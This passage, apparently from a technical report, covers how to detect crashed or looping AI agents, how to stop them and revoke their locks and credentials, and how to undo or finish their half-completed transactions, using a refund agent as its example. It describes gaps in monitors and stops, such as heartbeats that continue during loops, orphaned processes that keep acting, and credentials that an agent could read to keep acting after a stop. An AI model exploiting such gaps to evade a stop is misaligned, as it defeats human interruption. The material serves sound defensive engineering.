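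An agent's expected state can change even when nobody changes the agent, for instance when a mail provider starts letting customers cancel scheduled messages. It is unclear how much time developers should get to update their agents.

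## Detecting that an agent has crashed or stalled

A person or program must detect that an agent has failed before it can be brought to a safe stopping state. Unlike a Level 3 car, which alerts its driver, a crashed harness cannot send an alert, so engineers build monitors that react when an expected signal does not arrive.

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

The simplest monitor for crashes and stalls is the watchdog timer, a countdown that a working program keeps resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the timer kills or restarts it. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) applies the idea to internet services. Each computation holds a lease, a temporary right to use the processor, and a watchdog terminates any computation that fails to renew its lease.

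A heartbeat does the same job across a network. Suppose the refund agent's harness sends a short "still running" message every 10 seconds, and a monitor on another machine declares a failure after three missed messages. Detection then takes about 30 seconds. If the network loses 1% of messages, and each loss is independent of the others, the chance of losing a given run of three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The harness sends 8,640 heartbeats a day, so the monitor would raise a false alarm about once every four months. Other thresholds give very different results:

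| Missed heartbeats before alarm | Approximate detection time | Chance of losing a given run | False alarms for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 1 in 100 | 86 a day |
| 2 | 20 seconds | 1 in 10,000 | 6 a week |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 1 in a million | 1 every four months |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 1 in 100 million | 1 every 32 years |

A company running 1,000 agents with the three-miss rule would still get about nine false alarms a day.

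In practice, message losses are rarely independent, because a faulty link or an overloaded machine tends to lose or delay several messages in a row. If the first message had a 1% chance of being lost, and each loss gave the next message a 50% chance of being lost too, the chance of losing three given messages in a row would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 400. A half-minute network outage would make every agent behind the faulty link appear to fail at once.

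### Crashed or merely slow

A longer timeout makes false alarms rarer but cannot rule them out. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), consider a network that never loses a message but has no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation may take. From outside, a crashed process and a very slow one look the same, because neither has sent anything yet. However long the monitor waits before reporting a crash, the process might only be slow and answer a moment later, but a monitor that waits forever will never report a crash.

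Earlier researchers had proved that, under these conditions, no deterministic method can guarantee that a group of computers will reach a common decision if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg showed that an imperfect failure detector is enough to get round this, provided that most of the computers keep working. The detector needs two properties:

- Completeness: for every process that crashes, some working process eventually suspects it and never stops suspecting it.
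- Accuracy: from some point on, there is at least one working process that no other working process suspects.

Such a detector can keep making mistakes about the other processes forever. Engineers can approximate it with heartbeats and an adaptive timeout. Each time a suspected process turns out to be alive, the monitor lengthens that process's timeout. This reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real crash.

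In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, a detector that keeps making mistakes may prevent the computers from ever deciding, but it cannot make them reach different decisions. Similarly, a false alarm in a refund system may delay a payment but must never duplicate it. Isis, an earlier toolkit, dealt with false alarms by forcing the wrongly suspected process to crash. Without a step like that, a replacement agent may start work while the original is still issuing refunds.

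### Supervision trees

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone switches, has a well-established method for responding to crashes. Armstrong (2003), one of the language's creators, recommends in his doctoral thesis that programmers "let some other process fix the error". Worker processes do the job, and supervisor processes watch them and restart them when they fail. A worker and its supervisor can run on separate machines. If the worker's machine fails, the Erlang software on the supervisor's machine generates the failure notice that the worker could not send.

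OTP, Erlang's standard set of libraries, offers several restart strategies. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, part of the documentation, describes three main ones:

- One for one: the supervisor restarts only the process that ended.
- One for all: it stops all of its processes and restarts them together.
- Rest for one: it restarts the process that ended and any that it had started after that one.

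Restarting one process is enough if the processes are independent. If they rely on each other's data, restarting only one may leave the others working from outdated information.

A supervisor also limits how often it restarts processes. By default, it allows one restart in any five seconds. If a process fails again within that time, the supervisor stops all of its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it must then either restart it or stop too. Erlang's *Supervision Principles*, an older document, describes this as passing responsibility up the tree when one level cannot correct an error.

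Restart and retry limits at different levels multiply. If two levels each allow 10 restarts, a process that keeps crashing can restart 100 times before the system stops restarting it. Joshi found the same problem in his agent harness, where one part tries a failing request three times and another repeats that for up to six rounds, making up to 18 attempts.

Armstrong also proposed that a system that cannot perform its task should try a simpler one that focuses more on preventing damage and less on providing full service. This resembles a driving system that abandons the trip and tries only to stop safely. If the refund agent keeps failing, a separate, much simpler program could record which refunds the payment processor has confirmed and alert someone. Armstrong adds that the system should keep an error log that survives the crash, so people can find out what went wrong.

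Supervisors respond when a process ends. If it is still running but stuck, they need some other sign that something is wrong.

### Loops

An agent's heartbeat normally comes from its harness, so it shows only that the harness is running. The heartbeat can continue while the model repeatedly requests the same action, the task waits for approval from someone who is away, or the agent drifts into work that nobody requested.

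Researchers have measured looping most thoroughly. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same inputs and result. They ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks that require many tool calls. It looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history and in 57.3% when the harness replaced older history with a summary. Harnesses summarise because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In this experiment, the harness summarised at 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words. Most agents in use can read far more, so the higher figure probably overstates how often they loop.

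Larger models also loop. When its history was summarised, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks in which it looped and 12% of the others. A loop is therefore a useful warning sign, but harder tasks may cause both the loops and the failures. Training Qwen3-8B to avoid loops cut its loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% but barely changed its success rate, which went from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

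Agents sometimes escape from loops without help. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent trying to open a mechanical puzzle usually broke out eventually, but it often used up its allowance of actions first. The paper attributes the loops to failed moves leaving the puzzle unchanged, which gives the model no new information to prompt a different choice.

A harness can detect simple loops by comparing each call and result with earlier ones. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. That rule misses an agent that alternates between two actions. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' behaviour, can detect these cycles by computing a short fingerprint of each state and checking whether a sequence of states immediately repeats.

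An agent may repeat an action and still be working correctly. For example, one that checks every minute whether a bank transfer has cleared may get the answer "pending" 20 times. The harness needs to treat such checks separately from other repetition and limit how long they may continue.

Blocking repeated calls doesn't stop an agent from proposing them. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested a blocker that refused each repeat and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Blocking can prevent a duplicate action, but the harness should end the run if the agent keeps proposing repeats.

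Some endless loops are visible in the code before anyone runs the agent. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could continue indefinitely while making costly calls or accumulating data. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, including one in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty reply, the program prompted it to "Respond with a real output" and tried again, with no limit on attempts.

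Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed case, but this is weak evidence of how often agents loop in practice. The researchers searched for faults in the code and excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that can't be seen in the code. They also found seven cases that their tool had missed.

### Measuring progress

A count of completed work is a better sign of health than a heartbeat. Candea and Fox recommend such progress counters and usually place them in the databases and messaging systems that a program uses. A counter inside the program can measure the work more precisely, but they consider it less trustworthy because a fault in the program may also affect the counter.

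The refund agent's monitor could count confirmations at the payment processor. If refunds normally take a few seconds each and the count has not changed for two minutes, something is probably wrong, even if heartbeats are arriving and the model is generating text. This check doesn't depend on whether the agent is looping, waiting or reading irrelevant records.

The count has to match the task. A simple payment counter would keep rising even if the agent refunded the wrong people, so the monitor should count only $40 refunds to customers on the list, at most one for each, and raise an alarm at any other payment. This is possible because the job has a definite list and amount. A task like "improve customer satisfaction" has no such measure, and drift is much harder to detect because every call may be new, successful and slightly off task.

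Waiting for approval is easier to detect because the harness itself sends the request. It can report the wait in its heartbeat, for example "waiting for approval since 14:05", and the monitor can apply a deadline. If nobody answers by then, the harness should treat the request as refused and alert someone.

### Limits on steps, spending and silence

Limits on steps and spending stop an agent even if nobody knows what is wrong with it. Joshi's harness allows about 100 steps per turn, where a step is one request to the model and the tool calls that follow. But the refund agent pays one customer at a time, so a healthy run needs at least 200 steps and this limit would stop it halfway. A fixed limit can cause the interruption it should prevent unless someone sets it to suit the task.

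A spending cap on model usage may stop an expensive loop, but it does not limit how much money the agent sends to customers. The agent could issue thousands of dollars in refunds using a few dollars' worth of model calls, so the company needs a separate cap on payments.

Popular agent frameworks offer limits on turns or steps, but developers may leave them out or disable them. Hou and colleagues found that limits can also be applied to the wrong loop. For example, a cap on each run of an inner agent does not stop an outer program from repeatedly starting new runs. Hou and colleagues recommend limiting retries, total time and the size of the stored history as well as turns.

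Silence from the model's provider is harder to interpret, because a model may reason for minutes without sending any text. Joshi notes that on screen this looks the same as a provider that has stopped working, which is the same problem Chandra and Toueg described. Joshi recommends separate time limits for the first piece of a reply and for gaps between later pieces, with longer limits for models that reason slowly. The harness may then wait three to five minutes on a silent connection before it first reconnects. Some harnesses wait about 30 seconds, which he considers suitable only for models that do not reason silently.

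There should also be a final deadline for the whole episode. Joshi's harness gives up after about ten minutes if a person is watching and after an hour or more if nobody is. He found that the deadline shown on the screen could be wrong. In one test with an overloaded provider, the harness gave up after about 260 seconds while still displaying the ten-minute limit.

### When to restart

Candea and Fox argue for restarting software that appears to have failed. In their "crash-only" design, the only way to stop a program is to crash it, and the only way to start it is to run its recovery procedure. Since programs have to survive crashes anyway, they see little reason to maintain a separate procedure for shutting down cleanly. Recovery code also becomes more reliable because it runs at every start instead of only in rare emergencies. Rebooting after a crash can also be faster. In their informal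 comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to reboot cleanly and 48 seconds after a crash.

If restarts are quick and harmless, false alarms matter less. Candea's doctoral thesis found that restarting small parts of a system at the slightest hint of failure made the system more available, even though some of those parts had not failed. An early prototype that used these small restarts completed 78% more requests under simulated faults than a version without them.

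These results depend on conditions that a software agent may not meet. Candea and Fox considered short requests within a single data centre. They required programs to keep important data in stores that survive a crash, and most requests to be safe to repeat. An agent's task may last for hours and involve several companies' systems, and repeating a payment is unsafe unless the payment processor can recognise the duplicate.

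A restart works best for temporary faults, such as a lost connection or a program that has run out of memory. It is much less useful if the task itself triggers the fault. Similarly, Armstrong wrote in a message to an Erlang mailing list that duplicating a machine protects against hardware errors, but duplicating faulty software does not help. If one malformed customer record crashes the refund agent's harness, the harness will crash again at that record after every restart. A language model's output varies, so a second attempt may avoid the first one's mistake, but this is not reliable.

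Restarting an agent can also erase the information that would have kept it from repeating an action. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 300 partly completed task histories, with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. A refund agent that restarts with only its original instructions has lost far more than one record, and it could refund the first 120 customers again, paying out another $4,800.

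The harness therefore needs to save the record outside the agent and restore it before the agent resumes. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records each external action before sending it. Like Cordon, the system does not blindly resend an unconfirmed action after a crash. It can also mark the task as needing attention.

Restart limits provide some protection, but they have to suit how often the agent crashes. Suppose the refund agent pays the first ten customers on the list, crashes after a minute and starts over. Erlang's default limit would never stop it, because that limit covers only restarts within five seconds of each other. If every payment after the first run is a duplicate, the company loses $400 a minute. A cap on the total number of restarts per task would stop the agent. Erlang also lets programmers mark a process as "temporary", so that its supervisor never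 restarts it. This setting is safer for an agent that makes payments, unless its harness can resume from a reliable record.

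## Stopping running processes and releasing sessions, locks and credentials

When a person or monitor decides that an agent must stop, the command has to reach everything working for the agent, which may include the harness, programs the harness has started, helper agents and outside services. Someone must then take back the locks, sessions and credentials the agent held. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Interruptibility is difficult in practice because a stop can succeed in one part of the system and fail in another.

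### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), covers the electrical equipment of machines, including groups of machines that work together. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains that the European edition has a third category of stop, in addition to categories 0 and 1 mentioned earlier. The agent column below is an analogy and not part of the standard.

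| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill: end the processes and leave everything else as it is |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cut the power | Wind down and revoke: refuse new actions, release what the agent holds, then end its processes and access |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt and keep the power on | Pause: halt between two steps, but keep the agent's memory, session and locks |

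A category 2 stop is not allowed in an emergency. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, it is only for changing a machine's operating mode. Pausing an agent has a similarly narrow use, such as when a healthy agent has to wait while a manager checks a name on the list. If a failed agent is only paused, it still holds its lock and can start acting again at any moment.

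An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override every other function of the machine, according to a clause reproduced in a manual from the motor maker JVL. A report from NIST, the US standards institute, contains two more rules that carry over well to agents. First, a stop stays in force until someone deliberately lifts it, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. Agents can easily break this rule, because a supervisor process will restart a killed agent unless it has been notified that the stop was deliberate. Second, the stop must also halt connected equipment upstream and downstream if leaving it running would be dangerous. For an agent, that equipment corresponds to the program that gives it tasks and any helpers it has started.

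### Inside the harness

Joshi built a desktop harness, Crewroom, and examined what a stop does inside that one harness. The study lists 30 design decisions, each with a rule, the situations that tend to break it, and a test. Most of the tests replace the model with a script that returns fixed replies, so that they can reproduce a fault exactly.

Once the harness has accepted a stop, it must not start any tool or send any request to the model. It therefore has to check for a stop before every tool and every request. If it checked only once per step, and a stop arrived during the first of three tool calls in a model's reply, the other two could still run. The harness must also withdraw any open approval requests, or a person who clicks "Allow" on an old dialog box could set off an action after the stop.

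To test the rule, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion" and sent the model nothing more. But the command ran to completion, and the harness exited only after about 30 seconds, with the code that conventionally means success. This happened in all three runs. In a separate run, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but that command also ran to completion.

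The harness followed the part of the rule about new requests, but it mishandled work that had already begun and recorded it wrongly. A payment falsely recorded as "aborted" could be made twice.

This is a test of one private application by its own author, with no second assessor. Three runs show that the fault exists, but not how common it is in other harnesses. Khan found similar results in six agent frameworks, which makes it less likely that Crewroom is an isolated case. Stops are also routine. In Joshi's logs of about three weeks of one person's use, the person stopped 40 turns (rounds of work on a message) and 320 finished.

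### Child processes and helper agents

When an agent runs a command, the harness usually starts it as a separate process, called a child, which can start children of its own. Ending a parent process does not necessarily end its children. A child that keeps running after its parent ends is called an orphan, and it can still change files or send requests with any credentials it inherited.

In Joshi's tests, stopping the harness had unpredictable effects on the processes its tools had started. When Joshi killed the harness outright during a 30-second command, the command also stopped in all three runs, so the abrupt stop worked better than the graceful one. But in 15 of 88 runs of the harness, processes started by tools were still running one second after it exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted.

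The usual way to stop a command and everything it has started is to put them in a process group, which the operating system can kill with one signal. Some programs leave their group to run in the background, so they do not receive the signal. Running the agent in a container or virtual machine is more thorough, because shutting that down ends every process inside it. The platform can shut it down even when the harness has crashed and cannot send signals.

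A helper agent is harder to stop than a child process because it has its own model loop and may run on another machine. Under Joshi's rules, stopping an agent also stops its helpers, and each helper's record shows who stopped it. It makes sense to stop the parent first, since a parent that is still running may replace a lost helper.

If an agent later resumes, its model needs an accurate account of the stop. Joshi describes a fault in which a stop closes an approval request and the harness reports the request to the model as denied. The model may then avoid an action that nobody refused. Joshi recommends different messages for actions that did not run, actions that did not finish and actions that another agent stopped.

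### Cancelling work on other systems

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a harness asks an outside service to stop by sending a notice that identifies the request. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) says that the receiving server should stop the work, free its resources and send no reply. The server may ignore the notice if the work is already complete or cannot be cancelled. If the harness hears nothing back, it cannot tell whether the server stopped the work or never received the notice.

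For a tool server reached over the web, closing the connection for a request counts as cancelling it. A crash that drops the connection therefore cancels the request, but so does a brief network fault while the agent is healthy. For a tool server on the same machine, the harness has to send a cancellation notice, which it cannot do after a crash.

Model Context Protocol handles long jobs differently, through an extension called *Tasks*. The server gives the harness an identifier for looking up the job's status. If the harness sends a cancellation request, the server must acknowledge it, but the job may still show as "working" and may end as "completed". The harness is allowed to delete its own information about the job as soon as it has sent the request. That is harmless for a search, but for a payment the harness would lose the easiest way to find out whether the money was sent. A careful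 harness would keep the identifier and continue checking until the job reached a final status. It should check promptly, since the server may delete old jobs after a set time.

Stopping a tool also depends on the tool's own code. The MCP Ruby SDK's *Cancellation* page explains that the SDK gives a tool a cancellation signal but never forces it to end, so a long-running tool has to check for the signal periodically. For a tool that issues a single refund, the only useful time to check is just before it sends the request.

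Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for passing tasks between agents that different companies may have built, has the same limit. The A2A specification says the receiving agent will try to cancel a task but that "success is not guaranteed", and that the agent returns an error if the task has already ended. According to Google Cloud's *Method* page, callers using Google's implementation should expect no more updates on a task after cancelling it, so they would have to ask how it ended.

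Neither protocol could guarantee more, because a cancel request takes time to arrive and the work may finish first. The harness should therefore use cancellation to reduce the number of unwanted effects, and still check what happened to each request.

### Leases

A crashed agent cannot release its locks, so an ordinary lock stays in place until somebody notices. In *Leases* (1989), Cary Gray (not the Gray who wrote *The Transaction Concept*) and Cheriton proposed adding a time limit. Their leases were for computers that kept local copies of shared files. A computer with a lease on a file could rely on its copy until the lease expired, and could renew the lease by contacting the server. Before another computer could change the file, the server had to get the leaseholder's permission or wait for the lease to expire. A crashed computer could therefore delay the others only until its lease expired.

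Short leases limit that delay but require more renewals. Gray and Cheriton found that terms of around 10 seconds were efficient for their file system. If the refund agent's database lock were a 30-second lease that the harness renewed every 10 seconds, other programs would get access within 30 seconds of a crash. A healthy harness could miss two renewals in a row and still keep the lock if the next one arrived before the lease expired.

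Lease renewals, like heartbeats, can continue while the model is stuck in a loop. One solution is to renew the lease only when the count of confirmed refunds has gone up, but the lease must then last at least as long as the slowest normal refund takes.

### Fencing tokens

A process that holds a lease can freeze for long enough to lose it, then carry on as if it still held it. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) made this weakness widely known. Some programming languages, for example, occasionally halt a whole program to clear unused memory. etcd, a data store that programs use for coordination, includes a demonstration of the problem, and the accompanying *contrib/lock/README.md* concludes that leases alone cannot guarantee that only one process acts at a time. Checking the clock before each action does not solve this, because the process may freeze between the check and the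 action.

The remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lock changes hands. The holder sends its number with every write, and the resource refuses any number lower than the highest it has seen. Hazelcast, a data platform, describes this sequence in its documentation. For the refund agent, it might go as follows:

1. The original harness takes the lock and receives token 7. It freezes just before marking a refund as paid in the database.
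2. Its lease expires. A replacement harness takes the lock and receives token 8.
3. The replacement writes to the database, which notes the number 8.
4. The original wakes up and sends its write with token 7. The database refuses it.

The replacement should register its token with the database before it reads the list of unpaid customers. Otherwise, if the original resumed before the replacement had written anything, the database would not yet have received token 8 and would accept the original's write.

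Fencing protects only resources that check the tokens. The company can add the check to its own database, but the payment processor doesn't check them and would accept a refund request from either harness. The company could send all payments through a small program of its own that checks the token and alone holds the processor's key. Otherwise, it has to cut off the old harness's access to the processor before the replacement starts.

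### The lock and the 50-minute session

When the refund agent stops, some of what it holds will lapse without help and some will not:

| What remains | Does it end by itself? | What the stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Child processes | Not reliably | Kill the group or shut down the container, then check |
| Database lock | No, unless it is a lease | Mark the unfinished refunds, then release it |
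| Administrator session | After 50 minutes | Revoke it |
| Payment processor key | Usually not | Disable it |

It would be unwise to wait for the session to expire, because an orphaned process making one change a second could alter 3,000 records in 50 minutes. Revoking a credential may not take effect immediately, because some services accept signed credentials until they expire, without checking with the issuer or against a list of revoked credentials. Credentials that last only a few minutes reduce this risk.

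Revoking access also may not stop work that a service has already accepted. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, points out that a long-running MCP task can keep running after the authorisation that started it has ended, and that the protocol leaves developers to handle this. The harness therefore has to cancel such tasks in addition to revoking access.

The order of the steps matters. If the clean-up depends on the agent's administrator session, revoking the session first leaves the clean-up program without the right to release the lock. If the lock goes first, another program may start changing records while an orphaned process is still writing to them. A workable order is:

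1. Block new actions and switch off automatic restarts.
2. End the harness, its child processes and its helpers, and confirm that none is left.
3. Mark the unfinished refunds in the database.
4. Release the lock.
5. Revoke the session and disable the payment key.
6. Check from another machine that the lock is free and that the old credentials no longer work.

These steps do not affect the 200 emails, which are in the mail provider's queue. The order of the steps also depends on the kind of lock. In many databases, a lock belongs to a connection and disappears when the connection closes, so ending the harness would release it before anyone had marked the unfinished refunds. The clean-up program would then have to take the lock again before changing the records.

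This order leaves the agent's access in place until the fifth step, which is too late if an agent is doing damage and nobody can be sure that every process has ended. Before the task begins, the company can create a second credential that lets a separate clean-up program mark these refunds and release this lock, and do nothing else. The company could then revoke the agent's own access at once without preventing the clean-up. The agent must not be able to read the second credential, or it could keep acting after the stop.

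Each agent also needs its own payment key, set up in advance. If the refund agent shares a key with the company's online shop, disabling the key also stops the shop from taking payments, so whoever is on duty may hesitate to disable it. With separate keys, they can cut off one agent without interrupting anything else.

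## Undoing or finishing half-completed transactions

After the refund agent stops and its lock and credentials are gone, the company still has a half-finished job. It can take back the refunds already made or pay the remaining customers. Database engineers faced the same choice long before language-model agents existed, and they developed two main approaches. One is to make the whole job take effect at once, and the other is to divide it into steps and prepare a way to offset each one.

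### Atomic transactions and two-phase commit

In an atomic transaction, either every operation takes effect or none does. Suppose a bank moves $40 between two accounts in the same database. If the system crashes after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the database cancels the withdrawal when it restarts. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992), a framework for comparing types of transaction, also requires that transactions running at the same time have the same result as if they had run one after another.

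If the accounts are in different databases, the databases have to agree on the outcome. The classic method is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport describe in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2004). (This is the Gray who wrote *The Transaction Concept*.) A program called the coordinator runs it:

1. The coordinator asks each database to prepare.
2. Each database that can make its changes writes them to permanent storage and replies that it is prepared. Before replying, it may still abort by itself. Afterwards, it has to wait for the coordinator's decision.
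3. If every database is prepared, the coordinator records a decision to commit and sends it to all of them. If any database fails to reply in time, the coordinator tells the others to abort.

If the coordinator fails between the second and third steps, after every database has replied, the databases cannot determine whether to commit or abort. Querying one another does not help, because none of them has received the decision. Engineers call such a database "in doubt". It normally keeps its locks until the coordinator is working again, since other programs might otherwise use figures that are about to change. A time limit on the locks, like that of a lease, would not solve the problem, because a database that aborted when the limit expired could become inconsistent with another that had received the order to commit.

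Gray and Lamport propose replacing the single coordinator with several that decide by majority. With three coordinators, the databases can still learn the outcome if one fails. In general, surviving F failures takes 2F + 1 coordinators, and ordinary two-phase commit is the case where F is zero.

An agent's harness would make a poor coordinator because every crash would leave the databases in doubt. Outside services are also unlikely to take part. A payment processor, for example, would have to promise a payment, hold it open and wait for another company's software to send a decision that might never arrive.

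### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses the related problem of long transactions that tie up a database and delay shorter ones. It proposes dividing a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other programs can use the database in between. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

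Each step therefore has a compensation, C1 for T1 and so on. If a saga fails after its third step, backward recovery produces this sequence:

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

The last step, Tn, needs no compensation because the saga has succeeded once that step finishes. As Chrysanthis and Ramamritham point out, a compensation semantically undoes a step but may not restore the earlier data. For example, cancelling a hotel booking frees the room, but the hotel may keep a fee.

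The alternative is forward recovery, which resumes from the last completed step and finishes the job. This requires steps that the system can safely repeat. A saga can also combine the two, going back from some points and forward from others.

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, uses a "pivot", or point of no return, to separate transactions that can be undone from those that must be finished. Before the pivot, the system can still compensate for the steps it has completed. After it, the system can reach a consistent result only by completing the remaining steps, which developers should make repeatable. For example, a refund could have three steps: mark it as pending in the company's database, send the $40, and mark it as paid. Sending the money is the pivot. If the agent stops before that, a clean-up program can remove the "pending" mark. If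 the agent stops just after it, the program should mark the refund as paid, because removing the mark could lead someone to pay it again.

### Going back or going forward with the refunds

If the company treated all 200 refunds as one saga, backward recovery would reclaim $4,800 from 120 people who are owed the money. Forward recovery would pay the 79 customers the agent had not reached, at a cost of $3,160. (Refund 121 has to wait until someone finds out whether it went through.)

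Undoing the work would restore an earlier state, but one in which the company owed 200 people $8,000. The company would have to make 120 charges and then start the refunds again, and many customers would see a refund followed by an unexplained charge. Leaving aside refund 121, this would take 319 money transfers, compared with 79 for carrying on, and each transfer is another chance for something to go wrong.

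Unlike the parts of a holiday booking, each refund is worth having without the others. A flight to a city with no hotel room may be useless, so it can make sense to cancel the flight. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) recommends making each transaction the smallest group of effects that must be kept or undone together. By that rule, the refund job is 200 small transactions, one per customer. A crash then leaves at most one half done, and there is no reason to undo the 120 that are complete.

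Undoing the completed steps is right if they were wrong. If a manager discovers that the agent was working from last year's list, paying another 79 people would make matters worse. Somebody therefore has to find out why the agent stopped before deciding whether to undo or finish the transaction, and a recovery program that receives only an error code may not be able to find out.

### Robust Agent Compensation

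A conventional saga has a fixed list of steps, so programmers can write the compensations in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, dealt with this by adding a layer around an existing agent that keeps track of what it actually did. The layer works as follows:

1. Log the call. Before each tool call, RAC writes a "pending" entry in a permanent log. Afterwards it marks the entry as completed or failed and saves the result.
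2. Retry. If a call fails, RAC uses error codes and a language model to judge whether the fault is temporary. If it is, RAC repeats the call, with pauses so as not to overload the service.
3. Try an alternative. If retrying doesn't work, a model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
4. Roll back. If that fails too, RAC works out from the log which actions depended on which, and compensates the dependent ones first. It takes the inputs it needs from the log, such as the confirmation number for a flight it has to cancel.
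5. Report. RAC adds an account of the failure and the rollback to the model's context, so that the agent can continue from there.

Suppose an agent changes a customer's flight and then fails to change the hotel. RAC restores the original flight. A second agent, which charges a fee for the changes, can see from the report that no fee is due.

Perera and colleagues acknowledge that RAC cannot yet limit a rollback to part of a task. If customer 121 had closed their account and the refund failed permanently, RAC would try to reclaim the previous 120 refunds. They argue that partial rollback would seldom help, because RAC rolls back only after trying retries and alternatives, but that argument does not hold for a task made up of independent payments.

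A second weakness is the assumption that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues adopted it because many harmless operations, such as printing text to the screen, have no opposite, and raising an error for each would interrupt normal work. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC could cancel a booking and report a successful rollback even though an email announcing the booking had already gone out. It would be safer if developers listed the tools that change nothing and RAC reported any other uncompensated action as still in effect.

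### How well RAC works

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, the same agent given written recovery instructions, and *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensations beforehand. They report that on complex problems RAC was 1.5 to 8 or more times better than recovery led by a language model, in both time and tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

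Some individual gaps were larger. On one planning problem, RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens, while SagaLLM took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens. SagaLLM used more time and tokens when something unexpected happened and the model had to plan again. In one test without limits, it went through ten rounds of planning, 5 million tokens and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

In other cases RAC was slower and used more tokens. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, it used 176,000 tokens, compared with SagaLLM's 100,000, and took nearly twice as long. Their success rates were almost the same, at 99% for RAC and 100% for SagaLLM, but the benchmark also counts handing the customer to a human as a success. RAC's extra tokens and time went towards completing 99% of the tasks itself, whereas SagaLLM completed only 2%.

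The most relevant tests involve failures that the task description does not mention. Perera and colleagues ran each of three such problems three times per system:

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
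| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is the clearest test of undoing work because the agent has to cancel the two successful bookings. RAC did best but used twice as many tokens as SagaLLM. These results came from a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers replaced it with the more capable GPT-5.4, all four systems failed the flight problem in every run.

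Three runs per problem are too few to measure reliability. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because SagaLLM's published code did not run, and Perera and colleagues repaired it after its authors did not reply. The results support keeping a log outside the model and using ordinary code to work through it, but they are weaker evidence for a particular speed advantage.

### Who writes the compensation, and when

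A rollback needs someone or something to decide what counts as the reverse of each action. Recent systems assign this job differently:

| System | Who writes or chooses the compensation | When |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | While planning the task |
| RAC | The agent's developer or the tool's maker; otherwise a language model | In advance, or during the rollback if a model does it |
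| Atomix | The developer who connects the tool | Before the agent runs |
| Agentic Transaction | The developer of a reusable skill (proposed) | Before the agent runs |

Writing compensations in advance gives people time to check them. A tool's maker also has to write them only once to cover every agent that uses the tool. RAC lets the maker add a label to the tool's Model Context Protocol description, for example to show that "cancel_flight" reverses "book_flight". A model that chooses a compensation during a rollback can take the current situation into account, but people may not have time to check its choice.

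In most of Perera and colleagues' tests, a language model chose the compensations, and RAC did about as well as when people specified them. This may be weak evidence about harder cases, because the researchers had supplied a reversing tool for the model to find, and matching a cancellation to a booking is easy. Many companies have no tool for reclaiming a refund, and a model might instead choose a tool that charges the customer for a new purchase.

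Atomix relies on developers to describe each tool correctly, then handles the tool's effects by type. It carries out reversible actions, such as hotel bookings, immediately and compensates for them if the transaction fails. It holds back emails and money transfers until the transaction is ready to commit, much as Cordon does. After a failure, it labels each effect as clean if the compensation worked, leaked if an irreversible action had already gone out, or unresolved if something still needs attention, so an operator can see what the rollback did not fix.

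Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on retail customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects. Most of the alternatives, including a conventional saga, finished two at most, but restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work from there did about as well as Atomix, with 16. Atomix had a clearer advantage with irreversible actions. In a separate test, it released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. Like Cordon, however, it can fail partway through releasing a batch of payments.

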